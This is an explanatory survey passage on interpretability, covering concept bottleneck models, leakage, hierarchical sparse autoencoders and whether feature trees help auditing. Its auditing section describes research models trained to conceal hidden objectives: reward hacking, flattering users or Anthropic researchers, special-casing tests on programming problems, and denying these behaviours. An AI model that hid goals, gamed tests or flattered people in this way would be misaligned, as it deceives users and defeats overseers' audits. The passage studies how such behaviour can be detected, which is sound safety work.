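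All the designs had trouble with partial absorption, which coverage doesn't detect because the parent is still active, only more weakly. Grandien and colleagues suggest that the pressure for sparsity may cause partial absorption, and that an SAE with more active latents and a consistent hierarchy could be more useful than a sparser one without a consistent hierarchy.

The overall statistics of the hierarchies were stable across three training runs. The same links may not recur, though, because two trees can have the same number of latents, links and levels and still connect different concepts. A link can also reflect the model without matching a human taxonomy. In the variant with several levels, one latent for "pool" has children for swimming pools, fishing ponds and billiards. These look different, but CLIP learned from captions, which use the same word for a swimming pool and a game of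 pool.

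## Networks that predict through a hierarchy of named concepts

Researchers use probes and SAEs to look for concepts in networks that nobody trained to contain them. In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) instead build the concepts into the network. One part, g, predicts a fixed list of labelled concepts from the input x, and the other, f, predicts the answer from those concepts alone, so the output is f(g(x)).

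They tested this on CUB, a dataset of 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, using 112 yes-or-no attributes such as wing colour and beak shape as the concepts. They trained the two parts in three ways:

- In independent training, f learns from the true concept labels.
- In sequential training, g learns first, and f then learns from g's predictions.
- In joint training, both parts learn at once, from a weighted sum of the errors on the concepts and on the species.

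The independent and sequential versions of the bottleneck model misidentified about 24% of the test birds and the joint version 20%, compared with 17.5% for an ordinary network. The bottleneck models got about 3% of the concepts wrong, while linear probes on the ordinary network got 9% wrong.

Koh and colleagues also pasted birds onto backgrounds that matched the species during training but not in the test. The ordinary network's test error was 63%, and the joint model's was 48%. Several species share each concept, so a concept is less closely tied to one background than a species is.

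### Correcting a wing colour

The scarlet tanager has a red body and black wings, while the summer tanager is red all over. Suppose f scores them as follows:

scarlet tanager = 2 × red body + 3 × black wings

summer tanager = 2 × red body + 3 × red wings

In warm evening light, g might mistake a scarlet tanager's wings for red. A person who looks at the photograph can then replace the wing scores:

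| | Red body | Black wings | Red wings | Scarlet tanager | Summer tanager |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 2.7 | 3.6 |
| Corrected | 0.9 | 1 | 0 | 4.8 | 1.8 |

After softmax, the probability of "scarlet tanager" rises from 29% to 95%. Unlike with TCAV, a person can set the concept directly.

Koh and colleagues simulated such corrections by replacing the network's predicted concepts with the dataset's labels. They changed all the wing colours together, because anyone who sees the wing can judge them all at once. Accuracy on birds improved substantially, but only after they had corrected several groups of concepts. In a second task, grading arthritis from knee X-rays on a scale from 0 to 3, correcting two of the ten concepts reduced the typical error from over 0.4 to about 0.3.

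Corrections worked best with independent training, where f had learned from true concept values. In one joint model that gave the concepts too little weight, replacing the predicted concepts with the true ones slightly increased the error. That model's f had learned to use the concept scores in a way that did not match their labels.

### How concept scores leak

Leakage occurs when concept scores carry information about the answer that the concepts do not contain. Crows and ravens both have black wings. Suppose g gives "black wings" a score of 0.95 for crows and 0.85 for ravens, perhaps because it also responds to the bird's shape. Both scores round to 1, which is correct, but f can learn that anything above 0.9 means "crow". If a person then confirmed that a raven's wings are black by changing its score from 0.85 to 1, f would answer "crow".

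*Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) measures this as

I(y; ĉ | c) = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c)

where y is the answer, c the rounded concepts, ĉ the exact scores, and H the remaining uncertainty in bits. If crows and ravens are equally common, the rounded concept leaves one bit of uncertainty and the exact score leaves none, so the leakage is one bit.

The early experiments used handwritten digits. In one example from *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021), the task is to tell odd digits from even ones, and the only concepts are "4" and "5". These concepts identify only two of the ten digits, but their exact scores contained much more information about whether a digit was odd or even. Random concepts unrelated to the task also leaked information, and the leakage grew with the number of concepts.

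This happens because an exact score reflects how far an input lies from the boundary between "yes" and "no". *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) describes the scores as a projection of the input onto fewer dimensions, which preserves some of the input's structure whatever the concepts mean. With enough scores, f can recover much of the input.

### Attempted repairs

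*Promises and Pitfalls* examines three fixes for leakage, none of which prevents it completely. The first is to train g before choosing the task, so that the task cannot influence the concept scores. The second is to add unlabelled entries to the bottleneck to hold any other information the task needs. The third is to remove correlations between the concept scores.

Rounding the scores to 0 or 1 removes the information in their exact values, but on CUB the rounded scores may still act as a code for the species. Koh and colleagues replaced the labels of individual photographs with a majority vote for each species, so every photograph of a species has the same 112 labels. A network that recognises the species can therefore predict all 112 labels without detecting each concept in the photograph.

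*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) tests for leakage by shuffling the concept labels among the training images and retraining the model. Because the shuffled labels have nothing to do with the images, a model that predicts through their meaning should do no better than chance. The paper's own design passed this test, but a label-free model, which gets its concepts from other AI models instead of human labels, leaked strongly.

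A low leakage score can also mean that a model does not use its concepts to predict the answer. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) compared four designs. One of them predicts the answer from the image rather than from the concepts, and it had almost no leakage, scoring 0.0017 against 0.0523 for an ordinary concept bottleneck.

Removing all leakage may be undesirable if the list of concepts is incomplete. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) points out that forcing f to use only the bottleneck can substantially reduce accuracy.

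### What a bird's "wing colour" score depends on

Concept embedding models, introduced in 2022, give f more than one number for each concept. For each concept, the network computes one vector c⁺ for "present" and another, c⁻, for "absent", and mixes them according to the concept's probability p:

c = p c⁺ + (1 − p) c⁻

The vectors also depend on the image, so they can differ between two photographs with the same p.

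Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, investigated where the accuracy of these models comes from. They first trained classifiers on the true attributes that an annotator had recorded for each photograph. The best was right only 37.5% of the time. This is not a strict ceiling, since only one person annotated each photograph and made mistakes, but it is far below the accuracy of the models. They then tested how well a linear probe could predict the species from each model's concept scores:

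| Model | Concept labels | Model's accuracy | Probe on the scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept bottleneck | Per species | 72.6% | 69.0% |
| Concept bottleneck | Per photograph | 58.2% | 57.2% |
| Concept embedding | Per species | 76.9% | 69.7% |
| Concept embedding | Per photograph | 67.5% | 52.2% |

With labels for each photograph, the concept embedding model is 15 points more accurate than its scores account for. A probe on its vectors recovered the difference, so the vectors contain the information missing from the scores. The ordinary bottleneck's scores account for nearly all of its accuracy, but they carry much more information about species than the true attributes do.

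Much of that information comes from the rest of the picture. When Saralajew and colleagues limited each concept detector to small patches of the image, the accuracy of a probe on the scores fell from 72% to 43%. Even then, a score labelled "wing" may not depend on the wing. In models trained on species-level labels, scores for head concepts peaked close to the head 80% of the time, but scores for body concepts peaked close to the body only 18% of the time, and scores for other parts often peaked near the head instead. With labels for each photograph, the figures were 59% for the head and 46% for the body.

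They also blurred the part of the bird that each concept describes. In the concept embedding model, this lowered the concept's score by only 0.034 on a scale from 0 to 1, about twice the effect of blurring a random area. Yet blurring the described part changed the predicted species in 19% of cases. Someone who checks the wing and corrects the "wing colour" score may therefore be changing a number that mostly reflects something else, although the study did not test corrections directly.

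### Splitting a concept into sub-concepts

The extra information in a concept's vector may include more specific concepts that nobody labelled. *Hierarchical Concept-based Interpretable Models* (Hill, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik, 2026) tries to find these concepts and add them to the model.

In one of their tasks, each image shows two handwritten digits from 0 to 6, and the answer is their sum. The only labelled concepts are whether each digit is greater than three. If all digits are equally common, someone who knew only these two concepts could guess the sum correctly for at most 13 of the 49 possible pairs, or 27%. The ordinary bottleneck reached 23% accuracy, but the concept embedding model reached 92%, so its vectors must contain more information about the digits than the labels do.

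Their method, concept splitting, has four steps:

1. Run a trained concept embedding model on the training images and save the vectors for one concept, such as "contains fruit".
2. Separate the images where the model predicts fruit from those where it does not.
3. Train an SAE on the vectors from each group.
4. Treat each latent as a possible sub-concept, and label every image according to whether the latent is active.

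Hill and colleagues name the latents by matching them to human labels, such as "contains apples", that they withheld from the first model. Among the latents under the right parent, they assign each label to the one that predicts it best, provided the AUROC is above 0.7. They drop latents that receive no label, then train a new model, a Hierarchical Concept Embedding Model (HiCEM), on the original labels and the new ones.

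The table compares the HiCEM's predictions of the sub-concepts with a control that has the same design but no labels for sub-concepts. The last two columns give accuracy on the main task:

| Dataset | Example of a split | AUROC, HiCEM | AUROC, control | Accuracy, HiCEM | Accuracy, first model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digit sums | Greater than three → 6 | 0.93 | 0.86 | 92% | 92% |
| Shapes | Polygon → square | 0.93 | 0.88 | 87% | 89% |
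| CUB birds | Dark wing → black wing | 0.85 | 0.81 | 74% | 76% |
| Animals | Patterned → stripes | 0.88 | 0.73 | 98% | 98% |
| Rendered kitchens | Fruit → apple | 0.88 | 0.75 | 65% | 66% |

Splitting helps on every dataset with little loss of accuracy, but the gain on birds is small. The matching is also lenient, because each SAE has 12,288 latents for vectors of only 16 numbers, which leaves many candidates for every human label. The scores in the table come from new images, which makes chance matches a less likely explanation, but they cover only the latents that matched. The first model needed only general labels, but the researchers used specific ones to decide which sub-concepts to keep.

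A HiCEM builds the vector for "fruit" from the vectors for its sub-concepts, weighted by their probabilities. If a person marks "apple" as present, the model also marks "fruit" as present and sets the probability of every other fruit to zero. This would be wrong for a kitchen with both apples and pears. Correcting sub-concepts tended to improve accuracy, though some corrections had no effect or slightly reduced it. On birds and kitchens, corrections helped the HiCEM more than a flat model with the same sub-concepts.

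Hill, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Digging Deeper*, add a third level. They replace the SAE with a two-level SAE based on Muchane and colleagues' design, so that "fruit" can lead to "apple" and then to "red apple". Only a new version of the kitchen dataset had labels for the third level. On that dataset, the average AUROC was 0.80 for ingredients and 0.79 for their varieties. The deeper model was 58% accurate, compared with 57% for the two-level model and 63% for an ordinary network. Corrections again gave mixed results, and some lowered accuracy.

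These hierarchies do not stop leakage, because f still uses the vectors. *Concept Flow Models* (2026) might reduce it by using a tree of decisions, each with its own concepts. According to its analysis, if the concepts are random directions, a flat bottleneck needs a number of them proportional to d to keep the classes separable in a space of d dimensions, and a tree with m decisions needs m times as many. With a limited number of concepts, the tree is therefore less likely than a flat bottleneck to reach high accuracy through meaningless ones. This does not show that the concepts in an accurate tree mean what their names suggest.

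### Finding a path through a given tree

Nguyen, Ding and Vidal (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Embedding & Pursuit for Interpretable Image Classification*, start with a tree whose nodes already have names, such as WordNet. They use a model like CLIP, which represents images and text in the same space, to get a vector for each node. The dictionary then contains the difference between each node's vector and its parent's. For a cat, the relevant entries add up as follows:

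cat = animal + (mammal − animal) + (cat − mammal)

The differences matter because the sparsest explanation of a cat photograph would be just "cat" if the dictionary contained the vector for "cat" itself. An ordinary sparse method can also choose entries from unrelated branches, such as "vehicle". Hierarchical pursuit instead looks for a connected path from the top of the tree to a class. It assumes that parents and refinements are at right angles, as Park and colleagues proposed.

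Nguyen and colleagues report that this method recovers the correct concepts more often than other sparse methods, with similar classification accuracy. With few training examples, it did better than the other interpretable methods on both measures. Some of the improvement probably comes from the constraint, since the correct concepts form a path and the method searches only for paths. The constraint rules out contradictions such as a cat that is a vehicle, but the method can still choose a consistent path that is wrong.

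### Decision trees over classes

An earlier approach, *NBDT* (Wan, Dunlap and colleagues, 2021), replaces the last layer of an image classifier with a neural-backed decision tree whose leaves are the classes. In an ordinary classifier, the last layer has a list of weights for each class. Wan and colleagues build the tree by repeatedly joining the classes or groups with the most similar weights, and they give each internal node the average of the weights of the classes below it.

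To classify an image, the model multiplies the activation by the weights of each node's children and turns the results into probabilities. A class's probability is the product of the probabilities along its path. Suppose the top node gives "animal" 60% and "vehicle" 40%, the animal node gives "dog" and "cat" 50% each, and the vehicle node gives "truck" 90%. Dog and cat each get 30% (0.6 × 0.5) and truck gets 36% (0.4 × 0.9), so the model answers "truck" even though "animal" had the higher probability at the top node.

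The tree does not describe the original classifier very well. On CIFAR-100, a dataset of small images in 100 classes, one network was 75.9% accurate and its tree only 61.9%. Training the network with an additional loss on the tree's predictions raised the tree's accuracy to 77.1%, but this more accurate tree explains a network that was trained to fit it.

Wan and colleagues tested whether the trees help people notice mistakes. Participants saw three images and had to pick the one the model had misclassified. When shown the tree's decisions, except for the final one, they were right in 237 of 600 responses. When shown saliency maps and class probabilities, they were right in 87. Guessing would give about 200 correct responses, so participants did only slightly better than guessing with the trees and much worse with the saliency maps.

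In another test, people classified very blurred images with suggestions from both models. They agreed with the tree in 52% of responses and with the original network in 28%, although each model was right on 30% of the images. When asked which explanation they trusted more, 65.9% of those who chose one preferred the tree's, and the share was 73.5% when the prediction was wrong. Wan and colleagues regard this as improved trust, though much of it was misplaced.

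### Verified names and guessed names

Researchers have verified some of the names in these models and only guessed others. The concepts in a bottleneck and the matched sub-concepts in a HiCEM have passed a test against human labels on new images. This test verifies that a score predicts the concept, but not that the score depends on the right part of the image.

For ImageNet, Hill and colleagues had no bank of labels, so they guessed the names of the sub-concepts. They trained a linear probe on CLIP's image vectors to recognise each sub-concept, applied it to the vectors of 20,000 English words, and took the word with the highest score. Twenty people then judged the names, accepting them as an example of the parent concept, or as the same thing, in 68% of responses, compared with 4% for random words. When asked whether an image labelled with the sub-concept showed what the name described,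 they answered "yes" 55% of the time and "no" 39%. The names are therefore too unreliable to accept without checking.

*MonoQPM* (Norrenbrock, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by not assigning names. It splits each mixed feature of a classifier into clusters of images that activate it in similar ways. On a combined dataset of birds and cars, this separated the birds from the cars in every feature that responded to both. The method needs no concept labels, but people must still work out what each cluster represents from examples.

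Wan and colleagues guess the name of a tree node by finding the most specific WordNet category that contains all the classes below it, so a node above "dog" and "cat" becomes "mammal". This rule gives every group a name, even if the network grouped the classes for a reason unrelated to that name. WordNet also has no suitable category for classes grouped by a shared shape or background, such as fish and boats.

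The preprint *NBDT* (2020) describes a way to test these guesses. Researchers collect images of classes that the model never saw in training, pass them through the node, and count how many go to the branch expected from its name. For a node named "animal or vehicle", 80 to 95% did. In a weaker network, the figure was 75% for animals and vehicles but only 55% for a node named "placental or vertebrate", where guessing between two equally common groups would give 50%. The name "animal or vehicle" is also incomplete, since one tree sent 88% of seashore photographs, which contained no vehicles, to a group of vehicles with blue backgrounds, mostly as ships.

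## Whether a feature hierarchy makes a model easier to audit

An audit tests whether a model has an important property, such as a hidden aim or a reliance on a wrong cue. Auditors often don't know what they are looking for, and a list of named features can suggest where to start. But the lists are long, and a tree might make them easier to search. Luo and colleagues, who built the four-level HSAE, mention safety auditing as a future use but have not tested that use.

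### From a label to an intervention

An auditor typically searches for latents that behave differently when the model does something wrong, reads their labels and passages that activate them, and then changes the latents to see whether the model's behaviour changes. *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026) describes a version of this process for comparing several models, which links a difference between them to particular features and tests the link with interventions. Barez and colleagues suggest that language models label all the latents and people examine the ones whose labels sound relevant to safety.

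In a small audit reported in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) gave GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, 300 sentences in which one person gives an object to another. The model had to name the recipient and was wrong 61 times. After correcting for the number of tests, they found that 146 of an SAE's 24,576 latents differed significantly in activity between failures and successes.

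The latent with the largest difference was active on 42 of the 61 failures and 3 of the 239 successes. Its automatic label, which scored 96 out of 100, was about cryptographic keys. The sentences weren't about cryptography, but "the keys" was one of the eight objects that people handed over in them. GPT-2 failed on 42 of the 45 sentences about keys and on 19 of the other 255.

It would be natural to conclude that the model confused ordinary keys with cryptographic ones, and that this confusion caused the errors. Moghadasi and Ghaderi tested this in three ways:

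- They removed the latent's contribution from the activations. The model then got two of the 45 sentences about keys right, compared with three before.
- They predicted failures from the raw activations, without the SAE. The AUROC was 0.929, compared with 0.927 using the 100 latents that differed most.
- They repeated the audit with five random seeds, which changed the set of sentences. The model failed on 75 to 93% of the sentences about keys each time, but this latent came first in only one of the five runs.

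The audit therefore found a real weakness, but the label suggested the wrong explanation for it. Counting errors by object would have found the same weakness without an SAE.

### Searching for hidden objectives

A fairer test of an audit is to hide something in a model and see whether auditors find it. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to pursue and conceal a reward-hacking objective, that is, to get high scores in ways its designers did not intend. Four teams then investigated the model without being told the objective, and three found it. Audits of this kind use behavioural tests and searches of the training data as well as SAEs, so we can't tell from the teams' success how much the SAEs contributed.

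AI agents can repeat the exercise from scratch, unlike human teams that already know the answer. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that an agent with chat, data analysis and interpretability tools found the same hidden objective in 13% of attempts. Agents tended to fixate on early hypotheses, and pooling the findings of many agents raised the success rate to 42%. Anthropic considers interpretability tools and training-data search key to success in this exercise. However, Anthropic developed the agents on the same exercise, so the results may not carry over to other models.

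*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) provides a much broader test. The researchers trained versions of Llama 3.3 70B to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, using either example conversations or documents describing the behaviour. They then trained each version, in one of two ways, not to confess to it. This produced 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models.

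An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools, and could make ten guesses at the end of each attempt. It succeeded in 35.5% of attempts with ordinary chat alone and 58.0% with the best tool, which used a second language model to write many varied openings for the audited model to continue as plain text. This tool did not need access to activations.

The SAE tool ran 50 general prompts through the model, listed the 50 most active latents at each token, and kept the tokens where those latents seemed to share a theme. It gave little benefit overall on any type of model, but it did help with one model that was sceptical of AI regulation. With chat alone, the agent discovered this scepticism in one of 16 attempts. With the SAE tool, it saw latents about AI governance and regulation, asked the model about them, and succeeded in eight. Two tools that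 only prompted the model succeeded in 15.

The long lists are part of the problem. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that agents have to work out which latents are relevant without knowing what they are looking for. A tree might help with that, but it would not help with another failure the paper describes. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that only worked for the test cases. The SAE tool gave the agents a good clue, a latent for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but they went on to ask general questions about coding.

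*Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) studied unexpected behaviour that nobody had planted. The researchers showed an agent a conversation and asked whether a specific change to the prompt would change what the model did. They had already run the model with the change many times, so they knew the correct answer. Agents that could also read the model's activations, through an SAE or either of two newer tools, predicted no better than agents that had only the conversation. The tools' outputs usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but the conversation already showed both, and the outputs almost never indicated that one caused the other.

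The researchers chose the three tools because they had helped in earlier audits, so this negative result is significant. But most of the behaviours were fairly simple, such as coding mistakes, and the test was about what caused them, whereas an auditor may only need to learn, for example, that a model is considering concealment. Karvonen and colleagues still think the tools can be valuable, but recommend treating causal claims based on them as suggestive evidence.

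### Known concepts and linear probes

If auditors already know which concept they want to detect, a linear probe is usually a better choice than an SAE. In 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared the two at detecting users' harmful intent in Gemma 2 9B. They tested the probes on new datasets with jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training) that were not in the training data. They also included prompts that only looked harmful, such as a request to repeat a harmful instruction in capital letters.

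The linear probe had an AUROC above 0.999 on this test. The best single SAE latent could not separate the training examples well. A classifier using about 20 latents could, but did worse than the linear probe on the new data. The SAE had lost some of the relevant information, since a linear probe trained on its reconstructions scored 0.048 lower on the new data than one trained on the original activations.

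In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) made a similar comparison on 113 classification tasks, such as telling whether a headline appeared on a front page. They used validation data to choose the best method for each task, with and without SAE-based classifiers among the options. With plenty of data, they chose an SAE-based classifier for 14 tasks, and including these classifiers slightly lowered the average test score. Including them did not consistently help with little data, unbalanced classes or wrong labels either, and they often did worse when the test data differed from the training data.

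The SAE was more useful for finding problems that nobody had thought to look for. Smith and colleagues noticed that one of the latents that best separated harmful from harmless requests responded to question marks. Only the harmless dataset contained questions, so a classifier could have succeeded by detecting punctuation. They removed this and other formatting differences before the comparison, and doing so probably helped the linear probe too. But Kantamneni and colleagues found similar problems with simpler methods.

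Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) argue in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* that this distinction explains the mixed record of SAEs, which may be worse for acting on known concepts but are powerful for discovering unknown ones. The audits only partly support this, since prompting tools also discovered unknown behaviours, and did so more often. An auditor who can collect examples of a known concept, such as harmful intent, does not need to search a dictionary for it, so a tree is most likely to help when the auditor has no particular concept in mind.

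### How much reading a tree could save

Suppose an auditor has a tree with the same four levels as an HSAE, and 20% of the latents below the top level have no parent. Every latent without a parent is a starting point for the audit, because no broader label leads to it.

| Level | Latents | Starting points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,048 | 2,048 |
| 2 | 4,096 | 819 |
| 3 | 8,192 | 1,638 |
| 4 | 16,384 | 3,277 |
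| Total | 30,720 | 7,782 |

The auditor would have to read 7,782 labels before choosing which branches to open, compared with 16,384 in the finest dictionary alone. At five seconds per label, the reading takes about 11 hours instead of 23. The time saved matters more for human auditors than for AI agents, which can read labels much faster.

Each branch the auditor opens reduces the amount of reading saved. There are 22,938 latents below the starting points, so fully opening a tenth of the branches adds about 2,300 labels if those branches are of typical size. If the auditor opens more than about three-eighths of the branches, the tree takes longer to read than the finest dictionary.

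Reading only the 2,048 labels at the top would be much quicker, but it would leave out nearly half of the most specific latents. Assuming that latents without parents have as many children as the others, a latent at the lowest level has a 51% (0.8³) chance of having an unbroken chain of parents to the top.

These numbers depend heavily on the 20%, which Luo and colleagues chose in advance. Hierarchies that researchers find in an SAE after training may leave out far more. In the image models that Grandien and colleagues studied, such hierarchies covered at most about half of an SAE's latents.

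Auditors rarely read a whole dictionary of latents. Moghadasi and Ghaderi narrowed theirs to 146 by comparing latent activity in failures and successes, and a tree would save little time on a list that short. But filtering by activity works only if the auditor has prompts that activate the relevant latents, and a hidden behaviour may appear only in unusual circumstances. An auditor can read labels from the top of a tree without such prompts.

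A tree also lets the auditor choose how much detail to see. The auditor could start with a latent for government and open its children only if the model's answers about government seemed odd, or test whether suppressing the parent has a different effect from suppressing one child. Separate flat SAEs of different sizes also offer a choice of detail, and one with 2,048 latents has no more to read than the top level of the tree. But the tree's links also show the auditor which specific latents to read next.

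A parent's label could also expose a mistake in a child's. If the "cryptographic keys" latent had a parent labelled "household objects", the mismatch would be a good reason to look at more examples. But a parent labelled "computer security" would make the wrong label more convincing. The same language model usually writes both labels, so both may well contain the same mistake.

### What a tree could hide

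An auditor who examines one response and opens only the parents that are active on it will miss any child that is active without its parent. If each parent is active 90% of the time when its child is, independently of the other links, the auditor will reach an active latent three levels below the top 0.9³ ≈ 73% of the time.

The HSAE's links were less reliable than this, averaging 77% in one layer of Gemma-2-2B and 35% in Qwen3-4B. If every link had the average reliability, the auditor would reach a latent this often:

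| Reliability of each link | One level down | Two levels down | Three levels down |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% (assumed) | 90% | 81% | 73% |
| 77% (Gemma-2-2B) | 77% | 59% | 46% |
| 35% (Qwen3-4B) | 35% | 12% | 4% |

The real figures could be higher if the failures are concentrated in a few bad branches. They could also be worse for the latents an auditor cares about, since the averages cover all links.

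The gate in Cao's Tree SAE does not solve this problem, because it turns off the child too when a parent is wrongly inactive. A safer way to use an HSAE would be to list the active latents at every level and use their parents only as context. This would find children whose parents are inactive, but it would save much less reading.

A wrong label can make an auditor miss more latents in a hierarchy than in a flat list, where it affects only one. With 1.6 children per parent, a latent at the top has about eight descendants on average (1.6 + 2.6 + 4.1), and the auditor may skip all of them if the top latent's label sounds harmless. The division of labour that Barez and colleagues suggest has a similar weakness, because people would never examine a dangerous latent whose automatic label sounded innocent.

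A tree of concepts may also fail to show a dangerous behaviour. One of the models in *AuditBench* gave only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and behaved normally with everyone else. None of the tools that used the model's internals helped the agent discover this. An SAE might have a latent for Anthropic and another for praise, both with accurate labels and sensible parents, but a tree that puts them in separate branches does not show that one leads to the other.

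### Limits on what a summary may leave out

An auditor who stops at a general latent assumes that the details below it do not matter. *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (Greenspan, Berman and colleagues, 2026) proposes a research programme that would test such assumptions and, ideally, prove them. The programme borrows from renormalisation, a set of methods physicists use to replace a detailed description of a system with a coarser one that still predicts its large-scale behaviour. For example, physicists can average over blocks of neighbouring atoms in a magnet and work out how the blocks interact.

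For a neural network, the method would start with a set of features, an ordering from fine to coarse, and a behaviour to preserve within a stated error. It would return a smaller set of features, ranked by their effect on the behaviour, and a limit on the effect of everything left out. If O(a) measures the behaviour when the activation is a, the aim is to show that

|O(a + r) − O(a)| ≤ ε

for every change r, within some range, that affects only the omitted details. Greenspan and colleagues call this property separation of scales. They would ideally like a strict limit, but consider a probabilistic one more realistic.

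A coarse description can have a small average error even when separation of scales fails, meaning that a fine detail has a large effect on the model's behavior. For example, the description might omit a latent that is active on one token in a million and makes the model insert a security flaw into code. The omission barely changes the average error, but it hides what an auditor would want to find. Similarly, if a model misbehaves only when a prompt mentions a certain year, an auditor who sees only a parent latent for dates cannot tell whether that year is present.

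To test whether a parent in an existing tree summarises its children well, an auditor could replace an active child with one of its siblings, leave the parent unchanged, and measure whether the model's behaviour changes. This could show where a parent is a poor summary, but it could not rule out every failure, because nobody could try every combination of latents and prompts.

Greenspan and colleagues acknowledge that researchers have not yet established which ordering from fine to coarse suits a network, and that there may be more than one. SAEs can be ordered by dictionary size, but the person training them chooses that size, and it may not match any scale in the model. Some physical systems do not have separation of scales, and neural networks may not have it in general either. Greenspan and colleagues expect to demonstrate this separation first in simplified models and under restricted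 conditions, so the programme does not yet offer auditors a usable guarantee.

### Comparing a tree with a flat list

There seems to be no published experiment that compares audits using a tree with audits using a flat list. The models from *AuditBench* would be suitable for one, although someone would first have to train a hierarchical SAE on a model of that size. Auditors could investigate each model under five conditions:

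- chat only;
- an ordinary flat SAE with as many latents as the tree's finest level;
- the latents of a hierarchical SAE, presented as a flat list that auditors can search;
- the same latents and labels, presented as a tree;
- the same tree with its links shuffled among latents at the same level.

Comparing the third and fourth conditions would show whether the links help, because they are otherwise identical. The shuffled tree would show whether the meaning of the links matters or whether auditors benefit from seeing fewer labels at a time. Comparing the two flat lists would show whether hierarchical training produces more useful latents, for example by reducing absorption.

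All auditors should get the same prompts, time and number of guesses. The researchers should record how often the auditors identify the hidden behaviour, how many labels they read, and how often they follow a false lead. They should also include models without a hidden behaviour, to count false alarms. Checking in advance where the relevant latents are in the tree would be useful, since the tree may make latents under well-labelled parents easier to find and the others harder.

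Sixteen attempts on each of 56 models would give 896 attempts per condition. If the attempts were independent and the success rate was about 35%, a difference of roughly 4.5 percentage points would be distinguishable from chance. The real threshold would be higher, because the models share only 14 behaviours and repeated attempts on one model tend to have similar results. Some of the auditors should be people, because Anthropic's agents had difficulties that a person would not have, such as keeping track of a long investigation, and a tree could therefore help one group and not the other.
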